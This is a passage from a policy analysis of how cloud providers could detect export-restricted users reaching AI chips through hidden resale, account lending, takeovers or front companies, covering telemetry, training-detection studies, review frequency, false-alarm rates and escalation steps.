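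A harder case arises later, when engineers at the new parent ask for logins. They are presumably working on the firm's behalf if they are helping with the shipping program, but if they are training the parent's own model, the firm is lending its account, even though everyone involved may think of it as helping a colleague. Separate logins would at least let the firm see who had used the machines. With one shared password, it might be unable to answer the provider's questions.

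## What can a provider see without reading customers' data?

Neither AWS nor the Singapore firm can identify the person using a shared password, but AWS can see when someone logged in, from which internet address and on what kind of device, and which machines were running. Providers collect most of this for billing and maintenance, and they don't need to open customers' files to get it.

Heim and colleagues gave the original account of these records, based on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six companies. They also examined how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record. Customers can fake much of the information about themselves. They can also disguise what the machines are doing, though this probably slows the work. But they can hardly alter the record of which hardware they rented and for how long, because the provider keeps it. A provider's records are therefore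 more reliable about the machines than about who is using the account.

### Five layers of records

Billing records belong to the provider, and partly to the reseller if there is one. They show who pays, with which card or bank account, and for how many machines and hours. The provider can use them to estimate how much computing a customer could have done. It multiplies the number of chips, their speed, the time, and the share of that speed achieved in real work. Heim and colleagues calculate that about 60,000 H100s would need 90 days, at 34 percent of full speed, to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the revoked 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run. By the same arithmetic, 64 H100s could perform about 3.6 × 10^22 operations in 30 days, or roughly 1/2,800 of that level.

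A new payer is probably the most interesting change in these records, but it usually has an ordinary explanation, such as an expired card, a reorganised finance department or a partner taking over the bills.

A provider sees much more about logins to its control panel, where customers start machines and manage users, than about logins to the rented machines themselves. A control panel login leaves a record of the time, the device, its language and time zone, and sometimes web cookies. The customer usually decides who can log in to the machines, and the provider may see such a login only as a connection from some address. A borrower who gets a login to a running server may therefore never appear in the control panel's records. When a new device does appear there, it is usually an existing user's new laptop or belongs to a new employee or contractor.

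Because the provider also runs the network, it can see the addresses that connect to a customer's machines and how much data goes in and out, even if the data is encrypted. Many providers meter this traffic, and some charge for it. The Singapore firm's program would receive many small uploads during office hours. Someone training a model on the same machines might bring in a large dataset once, send and receive little for weeks, and then copy out the result. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. But a backup, a move to another cloud, or the firm's own engineers training a new version of their program could produce the same volume.

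*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more ambitious use of this traffic. A device on the data centre's link to the outside world would record a digital fingerprint of everything that passes and the time it passed, and the operator would later show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. In a rented data centre, the operator would presumably need the customer's help, because only the customer can say what the traffic was for.

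A provider can see management commands, such as those to start a machine, create a user or raise a spending limit, because they pass through its own systems. Its records show which login gave each command and when. They can reveal preparations, such as a new administrator requesting more GPUs an hour after being added. Unusual commands helped AWS spot the mining intrusions of November 2025. But a company starting a project also creates users and requests more machines, and many customers have scripts that issue hundreds of commands a day. Someone who takes over machines that are already running may not need to issue any management commands.

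The last layer consists of measurements from the machines, such as electricity use, the traffic between servers, and how busy each GPU's cores and memory are. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collected the first two to monitor their equipment, and that some collected the third. Traffic between servers shows which of them are working on the same job, even when nobody can tell what the job is. Suppose the firm's eight servers have always worked separately, and then six of them begin exchanging data constantly. That would fit equally well with the firm selling the six servers' 48 GPUs to an outsider or with its own engineers starting to train a larger model.

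How much this traffic reveals depends on where the provider measures it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), tapping the links between individual chips would be very difficult, partly because they carry terabytes per second. The links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap, but they reveal less of the computation.

### What the customer rents

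The provider sees most when it runs the software as well as the machines. In a managed training service, for example, the provider starts each job the customer submits, so it knows that the job is a training run, how many GPUs it uses and when it ends. The provider sees less as customers take over more of the software and, eventually, the building.

| What the customer rents | What the provider can normally see | What it cannot normally see |
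|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The type, size and timing of each job, and the login that started it | The contents of the data, unless its terms or the law allow it |
| Virtual machine, a software-defined computer on the provider's server | Commands, network traffic, and the load on the server underneath | Programs and users inside the virtual machine |
| Whole server | Network traffic, electricity use, and the server's hardware health | Programs and users on the server |
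| Building or hall, with the tenant's own machines | Electricity and cooling, and perhaps the volume of traffic on outside links | The tenant's customers, logins and individual jobs |

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes an arrangement called pass-through, in which the provider assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine and only the driver inside that machine operates them. The customer then controls the software that would normally report how busy the GPUs are. The provider may still get some readings through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to maintain a server remotely.

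A provider can learn a lot about a workload from outside the virtual machine. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien et al., 2025) describes a monitoring system for cloud operators who cannot look inside their customers' machines. It uses only readings available on the provider's side and adds less than 2 percent to the load. In one test on two GPUs, the researchers gave a training job a badly placed network connection, which made the run 10.5 percent longer. The system distinguished the faulty runs from the healthy ones and identified the cause. However, the researchers designed it to find inefficient work and didn't test whether it could recognise a new user.

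A landlord that leases out a whole hall has to rely mostly on the electricity meter. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that large training runs keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months, with occasional drops to 20–25 percent of that level within seconds. Power demand from inference, the use of a finished model, varies more randomly. The landlord could perhaps tell that a tenant was training a large model, but a tenant like the Dutch company in Norway might have dozens of customers sharing one meter.

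### What encrypted computing removes

Confidential computing, the industry's name for encrypted computing, is meant to protect customers from the provider. The customer's virtual machine runs in memory encrypted with keys that the provider's software never holds, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. Nvidia also encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU and, on Blackwell chips, the links between GPUs in the same server. The older Hopper generation leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted.

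For a provider looking for signs of a restricted user, losing measurements from the GPU matters more than losing access to the customer's data, which it wasn't supposed to read anyway. In the full confidential mode, the GPU disables its performance counters because they could reveal what the customer's code is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that this mode also limits the management controller to reading basic information about the card's health.

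The provider still knows who pays, how many GPUs it has assigned, how long they run, how much data crosses the network and how much electricity the server uses. It can also cut off the customer's service. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, point out that the technology protects the secrecy and integrity of data but not its availability, so whoever controls the host can deny service.

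A hospital or bank may use encrypted computing to comply with privacy laws, so turning it on is weak evidence of misuse. It also slows training. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor, measured an 18–32 percent loss of training speed on Blackwell, which would stretch a 100-day run to between 122 and 147 days. In principle, a customer could also use encrypted computing to prove something about its work to the provider without revealing the rest, but Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that such proofs still needed development.

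### Telling AI training from other work

Suppose the Singapore firm has told AWS that it only runs a finished model, and AWS wants to check for physical signs that someone is training one instead. Running a finished model, called inference, needs only a forward calculation. Training also needs a backward calculation to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward one, and then it updates the parameters. When many chips train together, they also alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, and their electricity use rises and falls as they do.

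In 2024, the best evidence Heim and colleagues could cite was a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 GPU jobs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They warned that researchers had run many of the jobs in such studies themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high in practice. The people running the jobs also weren't trying to hide anything.

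Four studies from 2026 tested whether disguised training could be detected. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that GPUs report once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a current probe, but fitted the detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in a whole facility's electricity use.

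| Study | Data | What it distinguished | Result on undisguised work | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Training from inference and non-AI work | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% detected for the hardest disguises, if new to the detector |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings from one H200 | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three of four disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
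| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | Declared work from anything else | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected, typically within three seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated electricity use | Facilities dominated by training or by inference | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | For the strongest disguise, 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

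Disguises also made training less efficient, which would matter to a restricted user short of GPUs. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28–69 percent. The strongest one in the facility study didn't slow the machines, but in a small test it required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

The false alarms look worse at cloud scale. If Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 percent applied separately to every 30 seconds of legitimate work, one GPU would set off about 88 false alarms a day. At Kimpson's rate, 64 GPUs would set off one roughly every eight minutes, although that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. A provider could reduce false alarms by waiting for a pattern to persist, as the facility study did over a day.

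The conditions in these tests also differ somewhat from those in a commercial cloud. The tests by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson each used a single GPU, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. The facility study had no measurements from a real data centre, and its detector can mistake other periodic work, including some large batches of inference, for training. A cloud provider can install electrical current probes more easily than an outside inspector can, because it owns the machines, but it would need a great many probes.

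Rahman and Tajdari's method needs no new equipment, but the provider must be able to trust the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying system. With pass-through, however, the customer controls the driver that supplies the readings and could falsify them, so the provider would need a separate, protected way to read the chip.

Kimpson's detector depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making that recording, the detector can learn to accept training and raise no alarm later. A provider would have the same problem if it made its reference recording of the Singapore firm's GPUs after the firm had lent them out.

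Measuring total electricity use is a much weaker check, because the energy used per calculation varies so much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that in the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format.

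Even a detector that perfectly separated training from inference would not distinguish the Singapore firm training a model to read shipping documents from a borrower training one for a Chinese developer. The categories of training and inference are also too broad for the exemption in BIS's November rule, since a shop's recommendation system and a chatbot both need training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could become harder to tell apart as developers use more computing to run models.

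### From the work to the person

A provider can establish the kind and size of the work from these measurements, but not who is behind it. To identify that person, it has to connect the measurements to login, payment and address records, which are less reliable.

Location is one of the weakest of these signals, though the most tempting to use. An engineer may work from home in another country or travel for a month. A company may route all its staff through one gateway, so that employees in Jakarta and Berlin both appear to be in Singapore. Relay services can make a connection appear to come from almost anywhere, and many people use them for privacy or because their employer requires it. A careful restricted user would probably not connect from a Chinese address.

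Login location also doesn't reliably show where a customer or its parent is headquartered, which is what BIS's test depends on. A Shenzhen company's German subsidiary may log in from Frankfurt every day, and an engineer at a firm headquartered in Singapore may log in from Shanghai while visiting relatives.

Several changes together are stronger evidence than one alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a given month 10 percent of honest customers log in from a new country, 2 percent change payer and 5 percent double their GPU use. If these changes were unrelated, all three would coincide for only one honest customer in 10,000. But they are often related, because a firm that opens a branch abroad may hire engineers there, pay from a new bank account and rent more machines. If two in every 1,000 honest customers did this in the same month, the combination would be 20 times as common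 as if the changes were unrelated. A provider could measure the actual rate among customers it knows well.

The order of events and the old users' behaviour help a provider tell the possible explanations apart. If new people appear, the recovery phone number changes and the old users never return, the firm may have sold its login or been bought. If the old users try to get back in and fail, theft is more likely. If both groups stay active, on different servers and at different hours, the firm may be lending or reselling part of its capacity, or may have hired a night shift.

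Links between accounts can reveal more than changes within a single account. If three supposedly unrelated companies pay with the same card, or the same laptop manages all three accounts, the provider has a reason to ask how they are connected. Anthropic used such links to find networks of false accounts. When the connection is innocent, it is often an outside IT contractor or accountant who serves several small firms.

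A single provider can't see whether a user is also renting from other clouds. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests that providers compare their largest customers using a cryptographic method that reveals only the matches. This would work for a company that used its own name everywhere. If the company borrowed accounts from four firms, the providers would have to compare payment cards, devices or addresses instead, which would mean sharing much more personal information about honest customers.

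Resale like the Singapore firm's can avoid most of these signals because the payer, administrators and control-panel logins all stay the same. The provider could still see new addresses connecting to the six servers, and perhaps a new pattern of work on them, but it would have to ask the firm whose addresses they were.

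## How much would periodic and behaviour-triggered review catch?

AWS could ask the Singapore firm who is using the IP addresses that have appeared on its servers, but a firm hiding a buyer has good reason to lie. A review works best when the person answering the questions wants the outsider off the account, as a theft victim does but a seller or lender does not.

The table estimates what each kind of review would catch on each route. End-customer disclosure requires the account holder to name every outsider who uses the machines. Nobody has measured most of these outcomes, so the entries are judgments based on what changes on each route and who would want to hide it.

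| Route | Repeated identity check | End-customer disclosure | Behaviour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised resale | Very little, because the reseller really is the customer | Most direct buyers, because the provider can compare names with contracts and invoices; few buyers further down the chain | Little, because new users and new kinds of work are normal for a reseller |
| Hidden resale | Almost nothing, because the seller still holds and controls the account | Careless sellers, who may not know they need permission; few deliberate ones, who will name nobody | Some cases, because new addresses and work patterns appear, though the payer and administrators stay the same |
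| Account lending | Almost nothing while the lender cooperates; some sold logins, if the original holder has disappeared | Very little, because naming the borrower would mean admitting the breach | Many abrupt handovers, because users, devices and working hours change together; few partial ones |
| Account takeover | Most thefts still under way, if the provider reaches the real holder | Little, because the holder doesn't know the thief, though the question may prompt a closer look | Most hurried thefts, because the thief starts many machines at once; few thefts of machines already running |
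| Front company | Little, because the file described the front from the start; occasionally a new owner or a newly listed name | Very little, because the front will say it is the only user | Little, because nothing changes; some cases where the work doesn't fit the stated business |

Disclosure looks most useful for authorised resellers, which have paperwork to check and a business they could lose. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that US cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they know with the government. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act and BIS wrote rules under it, providers would have to verify that both buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed.

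Such a duty would also affect hidden resale. The Singapore firm might have sold its spare computing time openly because nobody had asked. Once AWS asks, the firm has to name the buyer, end the sale or lie in writing. The share of sellers who would choose each option is unknown, but a seller that lied in writing would find it harder to claim later that the breach was an oversight.

### How often should a provider review?

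Suppose a provider reviews each customer once a year on a random date, and one customer lends out its account for 90 days. The chance that the review falls during the loan is 90 ÷ 365, or about 25 percent. If the reviewer recognises only half of the loans under way, the chance of catching this one falls to about 12 percent.

A review that finds the loan will come halfway through on average, after the borrower has had 45 days of access. Even a yearly review that never missed would have only a 25 percent chance of preventing half of the borrowed computing, so it would prevent about 12 percent on average. The next table repeats the calculation for shorter intervals, assuming that every review succeeds, the loan starts at a random point between reviews, and the provider cuts off access the same day.

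| Time between reviews | Chance that a review falls within a 90-day loan | Average share of the computing prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 25% | 12% |
| 182 days | 49% | 25% |
| 91 days | 99% | 49% |
| 30 days | 100% | 83% |

Reviewing customers quarterly instead of yearly takes four times the work and prevents four times as much misuse. Going from quarterly to monthly triples the work but less than doubles the benefit. If each review takes two hours, reviewing 100,000 customers once a year would take about 100 full-time staff, and reviewing them monthly would take about 1,200.

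Repeating a review also helps less if it fails for the same reason every time. Three monthly reviews, each with an independent 50 percent chance of catching a loan, would catch 88 percent of 90-day loans. But a director who can show a valid passport in January can show it again in February and March, so three passport checks are hardly better than one.

The review date should be unpredictable. If the provider always reviews the Singapore firm on the anniversary of its signup, the firm can start a 90-day loan the next day and finish it nine months before the next review. A random date costs the provider no more and restores the 25 percent chance that the review falls during the loan.

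### What does each day of delay cost?

This illustration assumes that 1,000 chips run around the clock until the provider finds the restricted user. If they are H100s, together they exceed BIS's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The last column gives the corresponding figures for the Singapore firm's 48 resold chips.

| Time before detection | GPU-hours from 1,000 chips | Compared with DeepSeek's V3 training run | GPU-hours from 48 chips |
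|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 168,000 | 6% | 8,064 |
| 30 days | 720,000 | 26% | 34,560 |
| 90 days | 2,160,000 | 77% | 103,680 |

After 116 days, the 1,000 chips would have supplied as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for V3. Blackwell chips do more in an hour than DeepSeek's H800s did, so these percentages understate how much computing a borrower would get from them.

If someone buys a login and keeps using it, the next yearly review will come about six months later on average. By then, 1,000 chips will have delivered 4.4 million GPU-hours, over one and a half times the V3 total. The Singapore firm's 48 chips will have delivered about 210,000, less than 8 percent of the V3 total. A slow review may therefore be tolerable for small accounts, but the provider needs to notice the sale of a large one within days or weeks.

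The main advantage of behaviour triggers is speed. A trigger that catches 80 percent of handovers after a week prevents about 74 percent of the computing in a 90-day loan. Even one that catches a fifth of them prevents 18 percent, which is more than a yearly review that never missed would prevent. The yearly review does better against quiet arrangements that last a full year. It would prevent half the computing, compared with about 20 percent for the trigger that catches a fifth of handovers. A provider could reasonably use both, with triggers for sudden changes and random reviews for arrangements that never set off a trigger.

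### Why would most alarms be false?

Triggers also flag honest customers. Suppose 50 of a provider's 100,000 customers are passing access to restricted users, and a trigger catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The provider gets 40 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The precision, or the share of flagged customers who are passing on access, is about 4 percent.

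Now suppose the provider runs the same test on only its 2,000 largest customers, of whom 20 are offenders. It gets 16 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so the precision is about 45 percent. Precision is higher only because offenders are 20 times as common in this group.

Even if the test found all 50 offenders, precision in the first result would rise only to about 5 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 29 percent. The original test would also reach 29 percent if 500 customers were passing on access, but nobody knows the true number.

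Published detectors would have the same difficulty. Rahman and Tajdari report that their detector finds 98.9 percent of training runs and that 97 percent of its training alarms are correct. The second figure is that high partly because 62 percent of the runs in their data were training. With the same detection rate and the detector's false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, a provider looking for 50 offenders among 100,000 customers would get about 49 true alarms and 3,060 false ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would be correct, even if no honest customer trained a model.

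Running a test more often produces more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers each month will flag about 11 percent of them at least once in a year if the errors are independent. In practice the errors probably cluster, because a company with staff in many countries will keep setting off the same location alarm. The provider can learn to ignore that customer's alarm, but it may then miss a real handover of that customer's account.

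False alarms also cause delay. At two hours each, the 1,040 alarms from one run would take one analyst about a year. If the analyst reviewed them in random order, a genuine case would wait six months on average, so the trigger would be no faster than a yearly review. Starting with the accounts with the most chips would shorten the wait where delay does the most harm.

### Narrower triggers and a second check

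A provider can reduce false alarms by requiring several changes before it flags an account, but it may then miss more offenders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 percent of honest customers log in from a new country in a given month, but only 0.2 percent also change payer and double their GPU use. Suppose also that 40 of the 50 offenders log in from a new country, but only five show all three changes.

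| Trigger | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New country alone | 40 | About 10,000 | 0.4% |
| New country, new payer and doubled GPU use | 5 | About 200 | 2.4% |

The narrower trigger is six times as precise, but it misses 35 offenders that the broader one flags. It would also miss most hidden resale, since the seller keeps paying the bill and may be using GPUs it already had. The choice of trigger affects both how many cases a provider catches and which routes those cases involve.

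Another option is to keep the first test broad and add a closer check. Suppose an analyst examines each flagged customer's company records, contracts and connections to other accounts, and this check confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and dismisses 95 percent of the false ones. Among all 100,000 customers, 36 true and 50 false alarms would remain, a precision of 42 percent. Among the 2,000 large customers, about 14 true alarms and one false alarm would remain, a precision of about 94 percent. However, the share of offenders caught would fall from 80 to 72 percent.

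These figures hold only if the second check uses new information. If the trigger was a login from a new country, looking at the login again will not show whether the user is an engineer on holiday or a borrower. Asking the customer also helps little when the customer is part of the arrangement, as Parks showed with his invented students. If the second check identifies only 30 percent of lenders, the two stages together cannot catch more than 30 percent, however good the first test is. With a first test that catches 80 percent, they catch 24 percent.

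### What would a size threshold miss?

Reviewing only large customers misses every offender among the smaller ones, though these calculations make it seem sensible. Suppose the 2,000 large customers belong to the original 100,000, and their 20 offenders are among the original 50. The provider catches 16 of those 20 but never reviews the other 30, so it catches only 32 percent of all 50 offenders.

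The loss is smaller when measured in chips. If each large offender passes on 500 chips and each small one passes on 48, the 16 offenders that the provider catches account for 70 percent of the chips. Testing everybody would increase that share to 80 percent but produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of 20, so on these numbers the threshold is a good tradeoff.

Testing only large accounts works less well once restricted users split their use across several accounts. Suppose a borrower wants 1,000 chips and the provider tests only accounts that have at least 250. If the borrower uses one account, the test has an 80 percent chance of finding it. If the borrower uses five accounts with 200 chips each, the provider never runs the test, and the borrower gets 2.16 million GPU-hours over 90 days.

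The threshold makes it safe for the borrower to split usage across five accounts. Without it, using five would be riskier than using one. If the test had an independent 80 percent chance of flagging each account, it would almost certainly flag at least one, and a shared laptop or payment card might then lead the provider to the others.

Lowering the threshold to 50 chips would force the borrower to find, pay and trust at least 21 account holders. It would also subject more honest customers to review. If 10,000 customers had that many chips, each run would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 20.

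A provider could instead keep the higher threshold and test a random 5 percent of smaller accounts each month. Each of the borrower's five accounts would then have a 4 percent monthly chance of a true alarm. Over three months, the chance of at least one true alarm would be about 46 percent, and the provider would get roughly 50 false alarms a month. That number of false alarms seems reasonable in exchange for making small accounts riskier for barred users.

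Banks have long faced this problem. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers have responded by spreading transactions across accounts and days, which is known as structuring. Egan and Heim recount that banks largely ignored the reporting duty until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Both reporting and evasion then rose sharply.

Small amounts of computing can matter even when nobody combines them. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring use below the threshold partly because a developer could send many small jobs abroad and free its own chips at home for training. The developer wouldn't need to connect the rented machines, so it would lose little by spreading the jobs across 21 accounts.

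### Adding up split accounts

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to find training runs that have been split into several jobs. The provider first flags a job as possible training if its total operations, its speed or the bandwidth between its servers exceeds a set limit. The provider then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, including those that run one after another and those that run in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. If the total is large enough or fast enough for a frontier model, the customer is inspected.

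They suggest setting the limit for a single job at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US executive order, so that the parts of a split run still count. They accept false alarms, arguing that few companies can afford to train a frontier model and that inspecting some of them needlessly would not cost much.

The argument is persuasive for a company that splits a huge run under its own name, but borrowed accounts are much harder to catch. The method adds up jobs by customer, so it would count accounts borrowed from five lenders as five separate customers. The proposal includes identity checks and reports to a central body, but if the lenders are real companies, those reports will contain five different, genuine names. The provider would have to look for data passing between unrelated customers, and the method could perhaps be changed to do this.

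The proposal also targets much larger runs than BIS's rule does. Even 1,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 90 days would perform less than a tenth of 10^26 operations. A provider would need lower limits to be sure of finding a customer of that size. Many more honest companies would then exceed them, and needless inspections would no longer be cheap.

Splitting a training run across providers used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and that developers could make the interval longer. Data volumes and internet addresses might reveal such a run, but probably only if the providers shared information. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts of a large run could train with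 almost no communication. They add that the experiments they reviewed were far smaller than frontier training. That difference in scale matters less for a restricted user who would be content with 1,000 chips.

### Have similar checks worked elsewhere?

There appears to be no published detection rate for cloud resale or account lending. Seferis and Fist support their method with analysis but have not tested it on real accounts. Kimpson and colleagues measured rates for recognising AI training, regardless of who is doing it.

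The closest measured evidence comes from telephone fraud using SIM boxes, which are devices that hold many SIM cards. A dishonest carrier sends international calls to the box over the internet, and the box places them again as local calls, so the carrier avoids the higher international fee. This is quite similar to hidden resale because each card looks like an ordinary local customer, and the phone company has to work out from its records that the card is carrying strangers' calls.

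*SigN* (Kouam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) puts the average accuracy of earlier methods based on call records at 94.5 percent. But accuracy can be misleading when fraud is rare. A detector that never flagged anybody would be 99.8 percent accurate on a set of 21,000 honest cards and 50 fraudulent ones.

A harder test gave much worse results. *Battle of Wits* (Kouam, Viana and Tchana, 2024) took the real call traffic of 21,000 customers, simulated their movements and added SIM boxes, then ran four common types of detector on a day of records. Some boxes did not imitate human behaviour, while others used the imitation features that manufacturers already sell, such as daily call limits and simulated travel between home and work.

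| Fraudulent SIM cards | Share found without imitation | Share found with imitation | Precision with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88–99% | 14–64% | 21–88% |
| 50 | 94–100% | 0% | 0% |

The 80 percent in the illustrations above may therefore be realistic for careless resellers but far too high for careful ones. One possible reason for the complete failure with 50 cards is that the detectors had too few examples to learn from, and a cloud provider with only a handful of confirmed lending cases would have even fewer.

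However, the boxes that copied human behaviour most closely refused most of the calls they were supposed to carry, because real people don't phone all night. A restricted user who ran borrowed GPUs only during the lender's office hours would similarly lose most of the computing time. Watching for seven days instead of one improved detection noticeably, which suggests that a cloud provider should judge an account on weeks of records, even though that delays the alarm.

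The comparison has limits. Phone customers resemble one another much more than cloud customers do, and a SIM card is far cheaper than an account with hundreds of GPUs. The test also used simulated movements, and movement was one of the most useful clues.

*SigN* suggests that physical evidence detects fraud better than habits do. SIM-box fraudsters often keep the SIM card in one place and the antenna in another so that the card seems to travel. The two then have to communicate over the internet to join the mobile network, which made authentication take at least 23 times as long as on ordinary phones. In tests with 12 phones and seven SIM boxes, this delay identified the split devices almost perfectly. Cloud providers have no obvious equivalent, because all their customers use the machines remotely.

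Food delivery companies have tried checking the person instead. Couriers in Britain sometimes rent accounts from people who have passed the companies' checks. Personnel Today reported in July 2025 that real-time identity checks had led Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats to remove thousands of couriers. Yet The Independent relayed another newspaper's finding that people offered accounts for rent "within 10 minutes of asking". In June 2026, CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* found drivers in California using rented or stolen accounts. None of these reports estimates how many couriers share accounts, so the thousands removed could be most of them or a small fraction.

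Face checks can also go wrong. In 2021, Uber Eats removed a courier, Edrissa Manjang, after he failed to complete several checks, and accused him of sharing his account. He argued that the system was discriminatory, according to Biometric Update's *UK delivery apps increase face verification checks as widespread account sharing alleged*. Uber Eats later settled.

Face checks work better for couriers than for cloud customers, because a courier has to be present for every delivery. A training job can run for weeks after one login, and the account's lender can easily pass a face check while it runs.

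A cloud provider could measure its detection rate by copying another technique from phone companies, which place test calls to see whether a SIM box delivers them. The provider could buy computing time from suspected resellers, or have its staff borrow accounts from a few cooperative customers, and then count how many of these cases its reviewers found. The result would be valid only for the kinds of lending that the staff thought to imitate. Fraudsters have also learned to exploit test calls by letting the phone company find their most obvious SIM cards, so the company learns little about the rest.

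## What should follow a flag, and how would evaders respond?

A flag gives the provider a reason to ask questions but rarely proves wrongdoing. In the earlier illustration, 20 of the 36 flagged large customers were honest, so suspending every flagged account at once would hurt more innocent firms than guilty ones. But if the provider did nothing for a month, the other 16 would keep passing on access to the chips. It makes sense to begin with steps that disrupt an honest customer little and save the harsh ones for cases where evidence has built up.

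### Six steps

| Step | Cost to an honest customer | Cost of waiting if a restricted user has the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Almost none, though the provider keeps personal data for longer | Logs expire, and nobody can recreate them |
| Ask who uses the machines and for what | An hour or two | The user keeps working |
| Seek outside evidence | Days of paperwork, and some confidential contracts disclosed | A false explanation stands |
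| Limit new capacity | A delay, if the firm really needed more chips | The account can grow past BIS's threshold |
| Suspend | Stopped work, missed deadlines and perhaps a lost client | The user gets another full day of computing every day |
| Report | A suspicion on file that the firm may never get to correct | Nobody can connect the case with others |

The provider should save its records before questioning the customer, because questioning a guilty customer warns them. It needs the payment details, logins, network addresses and management commands from before and after the change, but not the customer's files. Egan and Heim also want providers to record large amounts of computing they supplied or refused, to help later investigations.

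The provider should call the phone number in the original file, since a thief may have changed the one now on the account. "Who are the people logging in from Vietnam?" is a better question than "Do you comply with our terms?", because the provider can check the answer.

An account holder who is cooperating with a barred user can supply a passport, a signed statement and a plausible explanation, so evidence is worth more if it comes from someone outside the arrangement or existed before the provider asked for it. The provider can call a client's public switchboard to confirm a contract, and bank records show whose money pays for the machines. The provider could also ask an engineer on a video call to pause a job and check that the load drops, which would prove that the engineer controls the work but not whose work it is.

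Limiting new capacity can start on the first day, because the customer keeps everything it already has. Suspension is more disruptive, since it also cuts off any clients who rely on the customer's service. The provider can reduce the damage by giving the customer a day's notice to save its work, or by suspending only the machines in question. When the evidence points to theft, the provider should lock out the intruder immediately, because the real customer will want that.

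The provider should report theft to the account holder and the police, and a suspected export violation to BIS. If a firm has only resold computing time without permission to a buyer who may legally rent it, the provider can enforce its contract but has little to report to the government.

### A tenfold increase and logins from Vietnam

Suppose the Singapore firm goes from 64 H100s to 640 in one month, and 12 new users log in from Vietnam. The 640 chips total about 10.1 million TPP, or 84 percent of BIS's threshold. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold for total computing. Applied to BIS's measure, those warnings would come at 379 and 607 H100s, so the provider should have noticed the increase before the firm reached 640.

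At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the firm now owes about $1.4 million a month. Payments still go through on the same card. The engineers who were already on the account are still active, and the operations engineer created the 12 new logins. These facts make theft unlikely but fit hiring, resale and lending equally well. The provider saves the records. It also stops the account from growing, because another 118 H100s would put it over the threshold.

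The director explains that the firm has won a contract with a shipping line and hired contractors in Hanoi to train a larger model. This is ordinary for a growing firm. The provider asks for the contract, the contractors' agreements and bank records showing how the firm will pay for the GPUs.

On the fifth day the shipping line confirms the contract, but it is worth only $300,000 a year. The bank records show a payment of $1.5 million from a four-month-old trading company. The director calls this company an investor but has no investment agreement and won't name its owner.

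By the seventh day, the provider should give the firm 24 hours to save its work, then suspend the 576 additional GPUs and the 12 new logins. The firm keeps its original 64 GPUs, so its shipping program keeps running. The director gets ten days to document the investment. The evidence suggests hidden resale, which would breach the provider's terms, but nothing yet shows that the buyer is Chinese. Even if the buyer were Chinese, 576 H100s are below BIS's threshold on their own. The provider should not accuse the firm of an export violation, but it should check whether the trading company is paying for other accounts in the same data centre.

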